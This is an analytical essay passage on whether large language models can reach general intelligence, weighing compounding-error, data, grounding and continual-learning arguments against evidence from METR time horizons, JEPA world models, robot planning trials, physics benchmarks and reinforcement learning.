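One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. He estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and withdrew his earlier proposal of a constant rate. But he was puzzled by the results for Opus 4.5. The ratio of its 80% time horizon to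 its 50% horizon was 0.09, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, yet the fit to all of its results gave a κ like that of other models. Hamilton also warned that the usual logistic curve fits about equally well and that there are too few data to decide between the two curves.

This explanation has a more basic problem, which Ord had already noticed in a 2025 footnote. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate within every task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The easy tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths, and the hard ones pull it down at short lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that whenever METR's type of curve gives a ratio of a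 quarter or less, a mixture of constant-rate tasks could have produced it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore compatible with compounding error inside each task.

The mismatch counts against a single failure rate for all tasks, and METR has more direct evidence that the rate varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each of these tasks, six independent runs would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Failures cluster in particular tasks, so success depends more on whether the agent can do the task at all than on how many steps the task takes.

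Repeated runs may also show how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require two hours without failure. If the rate falls with time, the double success is less likely. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose rate clearly fell. For the five leading models in the older release, the rate seemed to rise. This could be because early mistakes made later ones more likely or because difficulty grows faster than human time, and these data cannot distinguish the two explanations. In the newer release, the apparent rise disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis is a preprint by one author who left much of the mathematics to AI assistants, so it is too early to rely on it.

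The ratio is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent for recent models and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its ratio would be 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32.

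The growth of models' time horizons is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument than the shape of the success curve. Even if success did decay exponentially with length, his formula puts no lower limit on the error rate e, so horizons can grow as e falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours. METR now considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. People also do worse on longer tasks, so a success rate that falls with length can't disqualify LLMs without disqualifying people too. In the data Ord used, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and a little over 20 percent of the time at 12 hours.

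### How much a text can teach

LeCun's argument about data compares LLMs with a small child. In 2024, he estimated that LLMs train on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times as much as the LLM.

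To conclude from this that LLMs are limited, he must also assume that general intelligence requires knowledge of the physical world and that text leaves out much of it. Both assumptions are plausible. People seldom write down how a wet plate slips or how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, because every reader already knows.

The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the capacity of a channel rather than what anyone learns through it. By this measure, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 1.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of about 2,000 novels, but learns almost nothing. LeCun has answered that redundancy is an advantage, because a network can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is a good reason to train on video, but it also means accepting that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much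 useful material there is to learn, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

Children born blind are a difficult case for Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack the data a child gets through vision. These children grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so intelligence doesn't depend on 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, though text alone may still not be enough, since they also have touch, hearing and a body. An LLM also reads hundreds of thousands of times more words than a four-year-old has heard. If the child nevertheless learns some things better, part of the reason may be how the child learns rather than how much data it gets.

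The argument applies fully only to models trained on text alone. It does not apply to a network that learns from video, whatever its architecture, and it applies only partly, if at all, to an LLM that is later trained on video. LeCun was still making the comparison with a child in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), although the leading LLMs were by then also learning from images.

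### The octopus and the Othello board

Another argument about data is that text has the wrong content, no matter how much of it there is. Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, traces this argument to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that symbols in a computer mean something only if they are connected to the senses, the body or the outside world. *Language Writ Large* (2024) gives the example of a child, who learns what "red" means partly by seeing red things.

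In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this into an argument about language models. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, praise is an adequate reply, because A supplies all the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

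Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, because text contains only the expressions. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, what someone with only sticks should do when chased by a bear, and got useless answers.

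Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions about fending off a bear, but this is weak evidence either way. The web has plenty of advice on bears, and the octopus in the thought experiment may have failed because it had never overheard any, rather than because it lacked senses.

A better test is whether a network can infer the hidden situation behind the symbols it receives. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello, each a list of squares such as D3 or C5. They gave it no rules and no information about the board. It learned to produce a legal next move more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though one move can flip discs in several directions.

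Li and colleagues then trained a second, very small network to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. This second network was wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares. They tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by altering its activity as if one disc had changed colour. Its predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the way Othello-GPT represented the board was simpler than it had seemed. The network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

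Language models trained on ordinary text also develop internal representations. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2. In a debate with Yann LeCun, reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed to internal circuits for mathematics that no one had programmed.

These internal models can be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, so that the model had to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. A network can therefore predict very well from a poor model of the world, so we can't conclude from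 good predictions alone that its model is accurate.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this. Othello-GPT represents, in some sense, which squares are occupied, but on their definition it still lacks meaning because nothing connects its squares to wooden discs on a table. Othello-GPT does refute the common further claim that a network trained on symbols learns only which symbols tend to follow which. That claim matters more for general intelligence, at least on definitions that count what a system can do. The octopus story and the taxi experiment each give a reason to expect poor performance in situations the texts barely cover.

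Their argument also applies only to training on text. A network that learns from images paired with words, or from a robot's camera, has access to things outside language. LeCun's requirement is looser still. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the reality a system is grounded in need not be physical, so a simulated world might be enough.

### Weights that stop changing

The last argument is that general intelligence requires lasting learning from experience, which LLMs cannot do. An LLM's weights are fixed after training, and whatever it picks up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Stal's *On the limits of large language models* contrasts this with brains, which keep adapting their connections. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* reports that in 2024 LeCun listed the lack of "persistent memory" among the failings of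 LLMs. The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories reflects the same weakness.

Stal goes too far when he writes that fixed weights cannot adapt to entirely new concepts without retraining. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in its input. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This required no change to the model's weights, but the model needed all the material again in every new session.

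The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* says that LLMs work within a fixed context window without learning from new experiences. This is only half right, because developers mostly get around the limitation by letting the model write notes to a file and read them later, which gives it persistent memory in the ordinary sense. Notes work well for facts and instructions but less well for skills, just as notes on swimming are no substitute for practice.

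Changing the weights after release is technically easy, because gradient descent still works. But the same weights store many things, so training on something new tends to damage what was there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested its old knowledge with general questions. Ordinary training on the new facts cut its score on those questions by 89 percent. A popular method that uses fewer computing resources, by training only a small set of added weights, cut it by 71 percent. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned just as much, and its score fell by 11 percent.

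SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described in the same year, lets a model write its own study material. After reading a passage, the model writes notes and implications and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that help it answer questions later without the passage. With this method the model answered 47 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But after a series of updates it did worse on the earlier passages. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with skills. Their model answers with the help of a demonstration, then trains itself to answer the same way without one. They reported that it could learn several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

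These laboratory results involve short sequences of lessons, whereas a person accumulates years of them. But they show that an LLM need not have fixed weights. Other networks can have the same limitation, such as a robot controller or a chess network whose developers freeze it after training. This argument therefore counts against any network that stops learning after training, and it has less to do with language than the other three arguments.

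### Mathematics and LeCun's answer

LLM-based systems have improved greatly since LeCun and the others made these arguments. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test exhausted.

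The two figures come from different problem sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and a faulty answer key can mark a correct solution as wrong. Such errors can explain only part of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors as FrontierMath overall, and every error had hidden a correct solution, the best score in July 2025 would still have been below half.

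This weakens the compounding argument in its original form. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and e = 0.001, the formula gives a success rate of 0.0045 percent. Reaching 97.6 percent without correcting any mistakes would require e to be about 2 in a million. Either LLM-based systems have become that accurate, or they find and repair their mistakes. In both cases, the formula is no longer much use for predicting what they can't do.

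It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 statement, in the interview that Slashdot relayed, that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". By 2026 he was making a narrower claim. Observer reported in June that he regards data from cameras, robots and other sensors as messier and harder to predict than language. In October, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported him as saying that LLMs do well in code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable. He cited as evidence that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

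This answer is consistent with LeCun's argument about data, which never implied that LLMs would be bad at algebra. Mathematics requires little knowledge of the physical world, and its answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. So success on FrontierMath does not refute his claim about the physical world. But "predictable" is a strange word for research problems that nearly every system failed a year earlier, and his answer would be more convincing if he had named them as the easy case beforehand. The comparison with a teenager is also imperfect, because a new driver has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, though LeCun would say that LLMs are missing this knowledge.

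This answer does more to defend neural networks under OpenAI's economic definition of general intelligence, which counts driving, than under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Even if LeCun is right about what LLMs lack, the networks he prefers may not supply it. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs but expects the networks LeCun is building to have many of the same problems, because they too lack explicit knowledge of objects, causes and events.

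## Networks that learn from video and other sensory data

LeCun proposes neural networks that learn from video without predicting what the next frame will look like. Suppose a camera films a ball that hits a post and bounces left half the time and right the other half. A pixel on the left-hand path will be 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. A network trained to minimize squared error will learn to predict p = 0.5 for that pixel, because that minimizes the expected error, 0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5p². The same is true on the right, so the network shows two half-transparent balls, which the camera would never film. Modern video generators avoid this blur by picking one possible future at random, but they still have to draw every leaf on the tree behind the ball. LeCun's company AMI Labs gave much the same reason for its approach in its founding statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs*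 (2026).

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene, and the summary can leave out details such as individual leaves.

### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how they trained it:

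1. Software cuts a video clip into blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them.
2. A transformer called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called encodings or embeddings.
3. A second copy of the encoder receives the whole clip. Its encodings of the hidden blocks are the targets.
4. A smaller transformer, the predictor, receives the encodings of the visible blocks, with markers for the positions of the hidden ones, and outputs a guess at each target.
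5. Gradient descent changes the encoder and the predictor so that the guesses move closer to the targets.

The loss is

‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

In this formula, x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder with weights θ, P is the predictor, and Δ stands for the position markers. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the target is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and the guess is (0.7, −0.1, 0.4), the loss is 0.3. The loss does not compare pixels, so a network whose encodings omit the leaves is not penalized for failing to predict them.

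The same freedom allows the network to minimize its loss without learning anything. If the encoder outputs (0, 0, 0) for every clip, the predictor can output zeros every time, and the loss will be zero. Researchers call this representational collapse. A network that predicts pixels cannot minimize its loss this way, because its targets come from the camera.

V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against collapse. The first, sg (stop-gradient), treats the targets as fixed numbers during training, so gradient descent cannot lower the loss by moving the targets towards the guesses. The second makes the weights of the encoder's copy, θ̄, a running average of the encoder's own weights, θ. After each training step, θ̄ becomes mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, with m close to 1, so the targets change slowly. For example, if m is 0.999 and a weight is 1 in the copy and 2 in the encoder, the copy's weight moves to 1.001. Collapse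 is still possible, since a constant encoding would have a loss of zero. Training tends not to end up there, but the theory of why is incomplete.

Other researchers have looked for less delicate ways to prevent collapse, in which a network encodes every scene the same way. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, adds a penalty to the loss unless the encodings of different scenes spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also adds a penalty against collapse. *UniJEPA* (2026), a preprint on a competing design, reports that V-JEPA 2's loss has six settings to tune and LeWorldModel's has one, though LeWorldModel's planning success rate is slightly lower (68.9 percent against 71.2).

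*Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) replaces the moving copy with a fixed encoder. The researchers first train this encoder to predict pixels, then use its encodings as targets for a second network. Fixed targets rule out collapse, and the researchers report state-of-the-art results on video tests. This success is slightly awkward for LeCun, because the targets come from pixel prediction, the kind of training he wants to replace.

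### Planning towards a photograph

Watching video teaches a network what tends to happen, but planning also requires it to predict what a particular action would cause. Assran and colleagues therefore trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained the encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failures and were not labeled by task or success. The new predictor takes the encoding of the current camera image, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the encoding of the next image.

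The user sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a goal encoding z_g, and the program searches for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimize

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the encoding of the current image and s is the arm's position. In the robot trials, the program looked one action ahead. It tried 800 random movements, predicted the result of each, kept the best ones, and drew new candidates similar to those. After ten rounds the arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the search started again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

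Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a network that imitates recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
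| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers helped the system. For the last two tasks, they gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Chance may explain why the robot apparently did better at picking up a cup and placing it somewhere than at only picking it up.

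The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, to the same robot data and planned with it in one of the laboratories. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task and needed four minutes per action, even though it tried only a tenth as many candidates. This shows that planning by generating video takes a lot of computation. The failures are weaker evidence that Cosmos had learned less about cups, because its search was much smaller.

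Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the loss in the next version, *V-JEPA 2.1*, so that it also covers the visible blocks. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this forces every encoding to include information about where things are. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report a success rate in grasping 20 percentage points higher than V-JEPA 2's.

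In *RoboJEPA*, Meta's researchers (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and gave them a picture of the final state but no intermediate photographs. The largest model succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at grasping, 50 percent at lifting and 27 percent at pick-and-place. The trials differ in other ways from V-JEPA 2's, but the low pick-and-place figure suggests that V-JEPA 2 relied on its three photographs for a good part of the planning.

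π0.5, a robot controller that Physical Intelligence built from a model of images and text, succeeded in 53 percent of attempts at pick-and-place, 5 percent at grasping and none at lifting. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because π0.5 takes written instructions and had extra training on this type of robot. They suspect that it failed at lifting because the verb "lift" is rare in its robot data. Still, the results do not suggest that training on text handicaps a robot.

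RoboJEPA's prediction error fell so regularly with increasing computing power that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the error of larger models. Simpler abilities also appeared first. In simulation, models could move the arm after about 10²⁰ computing operations of training, get round an obstacle after about 10²¹, and push an object towards a target after about 10²². But the error curve flattens out well above zero, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the present data and training, in which case more computing power alone would improve them little.

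A JEPA that plans several steps ahead feeds its own predictions back in, much as an LLM does with its tokens, so LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies to his own architecture too. Assran and colleagues list the build-up of errors as an obstacle to long plans. One familiar remedy is to correct the plan with a new camera image after each action. Another is to train models on their own predictions so that they learn to tolerate mistakes, as Zholus and colleagues did. When their models trained on only two steps in a row, small ones often beat large ones at getting round an obstacle, but when they trained on ten, success rose with computing power.

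Video leaves things out too, such as how firmly a hand is holding something. In *Touch-JEPA* (2026), a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1 grasped and lifted an object in 27 of 50 scenes, and a planner based on a network that had also learned from touch succeeded in 43.

### Networks that generate what they predict

Most companies working on world models still build systems that generate pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through, drawing each frame in response to the controls. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. World Labs' model Atlas generates images, 3D scenes and up to a minute of video. The company's paper, *Atlas* (2026), reports that the model improves with more computing power, as language models do.

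The two approaches can be combined. PAN 2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts how an internal representation will change and then reconstructs the video from it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Because the model must reconstruct the right video from the representation, the representation cannot collapse to a constant, but it has to keep some of the detail that a JEPA can discard.

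In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argued that video generators could become general-purpose tools for vision, as LLMs did for language. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written task, and had it generate a video of the task being done. Without training for these particular tasks, Veo 3 could trace the outlines of objects, complete symmetrical patterns and move a marker through a maze. It solved 78 percent of mazes on a five-by-five grid within ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

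Counting success within ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard, a 14 percent success rate per attempt would solve 78 percent of them in ten tries. It is also unclear how much of this is new to the model, because the web has many videos of people solving mazes and Google has not published the training data. Veo 3 also relies on language, since it learned from captioned videos and an LLM rewrites the user's instruction before the generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Google's Gemini model could not reliably solve the main tasks from the picture alone, so the LLM probably does not account for all of Veo 3's success. Still, the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 suggests that training on video, like training on text, can produce broad abilities that nobody planned. It is also evidence against the view that training a network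 to generate pixels is wasteful.

### Physical laws or surface regularities

A generated video can look right and still get the physics wrong. In January 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a test in which a model receives the beginning of a video and has to continue it. The videos show 66 staged events, such as falling dominoes and spreading liquids. The researchers filmed each event twice, because even real dominoes never fall exactly the same way. A score of 100 means that the model's video is as close to the real one as the second take is. The best model scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

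Scores soon rose. In April 2025 the company Sand AI reported 56 for its generator MAGI-1. In January 2026 Jianhao Yuan and colleagues reported reaching 62.6 by using V-JEPA 2 to steer a generator towards more plausible videos. So V-JEPA 2 had apparently learned something about physics that the generator either had not learned or did not use.

Psychologists test infants by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they stare. In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for networks. They compared pairs of clips, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and one in which it vanishes. A network passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip. The first V-JEPA passed 98 percent of the time on one standard set, where guessing would give 50 percent. A network that predicted pixels and an LLM that accepts video both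 scored close to chance. This is the best evidence that LeCun's objective makes a difference. But on a harder set with more complex scenes, which Meta released in June 2025, V-JEPA 2 was not far above chance, while people got nearly everything right.

A network that has learned that balls do not vanish may still not have learned a law of motion. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance trained video generators on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that rolled, fell and collided. Because they wrote the simulator, they knew the exact laws and could control which speeds and sizes appeared in training. Within the training range, the balls in the generated videos moved at almost exactly the right speed. Outside it, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger networks nor more clips helped.

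When the networks made mistakes, they seemed to copy the most similar example from their training. A network trained only on fast balls made slow balls speed up. When every ball in training was one colour and every square another, a ball in the squares' colour turned into a square. The networks did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 percent.

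Keyon Vafa, whose taxi experiment showed that a network can predict well from a poor map, ran a similar test on planetary orbits in 2025 with other colleagues. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the rule its answers followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

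The training objective may have caused these last two failures, which cannot be due to text because Kang's networks learned from video and Vafa's from coordinates. An orbit is an ellipse, so a network can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past ones, and the loss does not reward it for working out the force. A JEPA trained on orbits might take the same shortcut, since its loss also rewards only prediction.

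Are neural networks incapable of anything better? In February 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported a transformer that did learn Newtonian forces from orbits. They made three changes: the network handled positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, it trained on slightly noisy inputs, and it could look back only at the last few positions. With a long history available, it fitted ellipses. With a short one, it had to calculate something like

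next position = 2x_t − x_(t−1) + aΔt²

where x_t and x_(t−1) are the last two positions, Δt is the time between them, and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. One success of this kind is enough to refute the claim that no network can learn such a law from predicting orbits. But Liu and colleagues knew Newton's answer and chose restrictions that suited it, so their result doesn't show that a network would find an unknown law without such help.

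Recovering Newton's law is also a high standard. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube, and many drew a curve, although the ball would go straight. People with a faulty theory of motion still catch balls and load dishwashers, so a network that fails to recover Newton's law may still predict motion well enough for kitchen tasks. Kang's results are more worrying in practice, because objects in kitchens do move at unfamiliar speeds.

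### What AMI Labs has published

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. At the time it had no product and no research result in its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and cannot release a product in three months. AMI Labs promises open publications and open-source software on its website. LeCun told an audience in June that the approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but not in the next year, according to Observer.

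In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI Labs' work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. As of December 2026, AMI Labs does not seem to have published a system of its own that outsiders could test. In a study released in late October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model trained on the right data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, as reported by Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. If that holds up, it would support LeCun's view that the right data matter more than size, though it would not show that such a model makes a robot perform better.

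The robot trials so far come from outside AMI Labs. LeCun and Rabbat co-wrote the V-JEPA 2.1 paper, but the model is Meta's, and Meta's researchers built RoboJEPA without either of them. AMI Labs' funding therefore reflects what investors expect of the company, while most of the evidence for the architecture comes from Meta, which LeCun has left.

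## Networks that learn by acting

V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video, and even its robot data were recordings of movements that people had chosen. Richard Sutton and David Silver, a leading researcher behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, think that intelligence comes instead from acting towards a goal and learning from the consequences. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to do this.

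### State, action, reward and value

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2015) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so it may accept less reward now to get more later.

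Rewards often come late. A chess player finds out only at the end whether it has won, after dozens of moves that may or may not have helped. The usual remedy is a value function V, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. Temporal-difference learning, a method of Sutton's that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain at length, corrects this prediction after every step:

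V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, r the reward and α the step size. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a win brings a reward of 1 and anything else 0, so V is the estimated chance of winning. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1. The program estimates its chances at 0.50, captures a bishop, and now estimates them at 0.70. The game isn't over, so r is 0. The error in brackets is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the value of the earlier position rises to 0.52. The positive error also makes the program more likely to capture the bishop next time. If it then loses on the next move, the error for the second position is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70, and that position's value falls to 0.63, so the capture will get less credit in later games.

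When V is a neural network, gradient descent moves its output towards r + γV(s′), treating that target as fixed, much as V-JEPA 2's training does with its targets.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot make it better than people at the most important ones. Sutton made a broader case against LLMs in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* the same year. Together they rely on four premises:

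- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
- A goal defines what counts as a good action, so consequences can correct the learner. Without a goal, nothing can.
- A system that imitates text has no such goal.
- Human text contains only what people already know, and developers will soon have used up the best of it.

The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The third was a fair description of an LLM after its first stage of training. Patel objected that predicting the next token is a goal, and Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them.

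But this does not describe an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, which follows the loop Silver described. Its state is the problem plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and its reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer. Silver and Sutton do not deny this, and they suggest that the transition may already have started with DeepSeek's R1 and with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was trained on about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

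When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton replied that it is a special case, because the consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned. The distinction is reasonable, but by drawing it Sutton gives up the claim that LLMs have no goals. The distinction also leaves out coding agents, which run a program, see it crash and try something else.

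Two complaints hold up better. The first is about where rewards come from. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing at the result, whereas someone who eats the cake reports the actual result. Silver and Sutton think that rewards like the expert's limit the learner, because it cannot discover recipes that the expert underrates. The second is the familiar complaint that LLMs stop learning on release. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the LLM itself does not, as when a model keeps notes.

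The premise about the limits of human text raises the question of whether reinforcement learning takes an LLM beyond what it learned from people. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the training may have made rare successes reliable without adding new abilities. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the original model failed on every attempt.

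Results in mathematics have since become much harder to explain as retrieval. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of 500 leading open problems in October 2026. In November, he credited Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (*AI #196*). It isn't clear how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results. Still, systems that started from human data now produce new theorems, which Silver and Sutton gave as an example of what human data cannot contain.

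Sutton concedes that a developer could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. He objects that, historically, researchers who start that way get attached to the knowledge, and others with more scalable methods overtake them. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, did overtake AlphaGo, which had started with them. AlphaProof, which started from a pretrained language model and then learned by reinforcement, is an example in favor of starting with human knowledge. Sutton's objection is a bet about research strategy, which is much weaker than a claim that LLMs cannot work.

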